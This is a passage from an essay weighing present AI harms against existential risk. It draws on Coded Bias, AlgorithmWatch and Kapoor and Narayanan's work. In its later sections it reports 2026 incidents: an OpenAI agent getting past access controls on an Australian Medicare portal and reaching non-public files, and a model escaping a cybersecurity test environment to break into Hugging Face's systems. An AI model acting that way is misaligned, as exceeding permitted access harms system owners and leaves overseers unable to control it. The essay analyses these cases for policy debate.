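0.1 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.009, or 0.9 per cent

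The second line shows the result if the first link is weaker than it seemed. Most experiments on feeds and polarisation have found small effects or none, and several of the best appeared after Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's paper. Those experiments were short, so they don't rule out the link, but they make this route to catastrophe less convincing than it was in 2022.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen warn that governments are adopting face recognition and other surveillance faster than laws can restrain it, and that a repressive state might use such tools to stay in power indefinitely. Ord would count that as an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived, because humanity would have lost its future. Kantayya's scenes in Hangzhou in *Coded Bias* are relevant to this risk, as is Buolamwini's warning about accurate systems, since a state that could identify everybody correctly would be harder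 to overthrow.

The other harms in *Coded Bias*, such as the unfair score given to a Houston teacher, don't make extinction more likely. A funder who cared about present harm only as a risk factor would have no reason to help the teacher. Ethics researchers can therefore accept that present systems might lead to catastrophe and still insist that present harms matter for other reasons.

AlgorithmWatch describes its own chain of events, in which rights violations weaken democracy, cooperation then fails, and existential threats can't be met. It calls this about as plausible as catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals, and complains that people who worry about the far future neglect it because it is hard to model. It accuses them of false precision and, sensibly, doesn't estimate the chain's probability. But "comparably plausible" is also a judgment about probability, and nobody can check it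 without numbers.

### After the incidents of 2026

All these arguments assume that people can tell present harms from future ones. This became harder in 2026 because AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, began breaking into other people's computers.

In June an OpenAI agent got past the access controls on a website where Australia publishes statistics about Medicare, its public health insurance scheme. It reached non-public files as well as public ones, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). OpenAI did not tell the government until September, and *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reports officials' anger at the delay. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the direct effects as minor. He still ordered a forensic investigation and told OpenAI's Sam Altman of his "extreme concern", according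 to Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (2026). Emails and texts later showed that the government had also caused delays, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

The opinion piece *We Are Catastrophically Underreacting to Artificial Intelligence* (Williams, 2026) describes a second case, from July. Without human direction, an OpenAI model taking a cybersecurity test escaped the test's closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

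The table sets the Australian breach beside other cases.

| Case | Has it happened? | Did the software go beyond what its operators allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Houston's teacher scores | Yes | No |
| Facebook's feed after 2018 | Yes | No |
| Medicare portal breach | Yes | Apparently |
| AI that permanently escapes human control | No | Yes |

When the two films came out, the harms that critics could document came mostly from software doing what its owners had set it to do, and loss of control over software was mainly a concern about the future. The Medicare breach is a documented case of such a loss, so the problem is no longer purely hypothetical. But the breach did little damage, a system that can get into a statistics website is very far from being unstoppable, and the chance of extinction is still a matter of judgment.

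The breach also bears on whether people would notice trouble in time. Richards and colleagues expect clear checkpoints before any disaster, yet here a government did not know for about three months that an agent had been inside its systems. Requiring quick reports of such incidents would help people worried about privacy or control. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed 38 safety papers and 21 ethics papers as connecting the two fields. Of these, 13 safety papers but only one ethics paper discussed this kind of public oversight.

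Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) divide the subject differently in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announces a new research organisation, STABL, and explains its outlook with a chart. One axis shows how seriously people take AI's power to transform society, and the other shows how seriously they take the obstacles that slow its effects, such as regulation, professional habits and the time organisations need to change. According to the paper, many AI executives score high on the first and low on the second, as do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who think that only slowing AI itself will keep people safe. Others score low on the first and high on the second, and want technology to fit existing institutions.

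Kapoor and colleagues take both future catastrophe and present harm seriously. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think people and organisations will determine how quickly it affects society. They want to reform institutions and build resilience, which is society's ability to withstand attacks and accidents. They consider resilience the most neglected defence. Their position develops the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet and objected to treating it as a separate species.

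Their position makes the distraction argument less important, because much of what they recommend would be useful whichever danger came first. A health department that secured its files, for example, would be safer from both criminals and stray AI agents. The main doubt is about pace, because slow-moving organisations delay only the effects of AI that they have to adopt first. OpenAI's agent got into the Australian government's files without the government having to adopt it.
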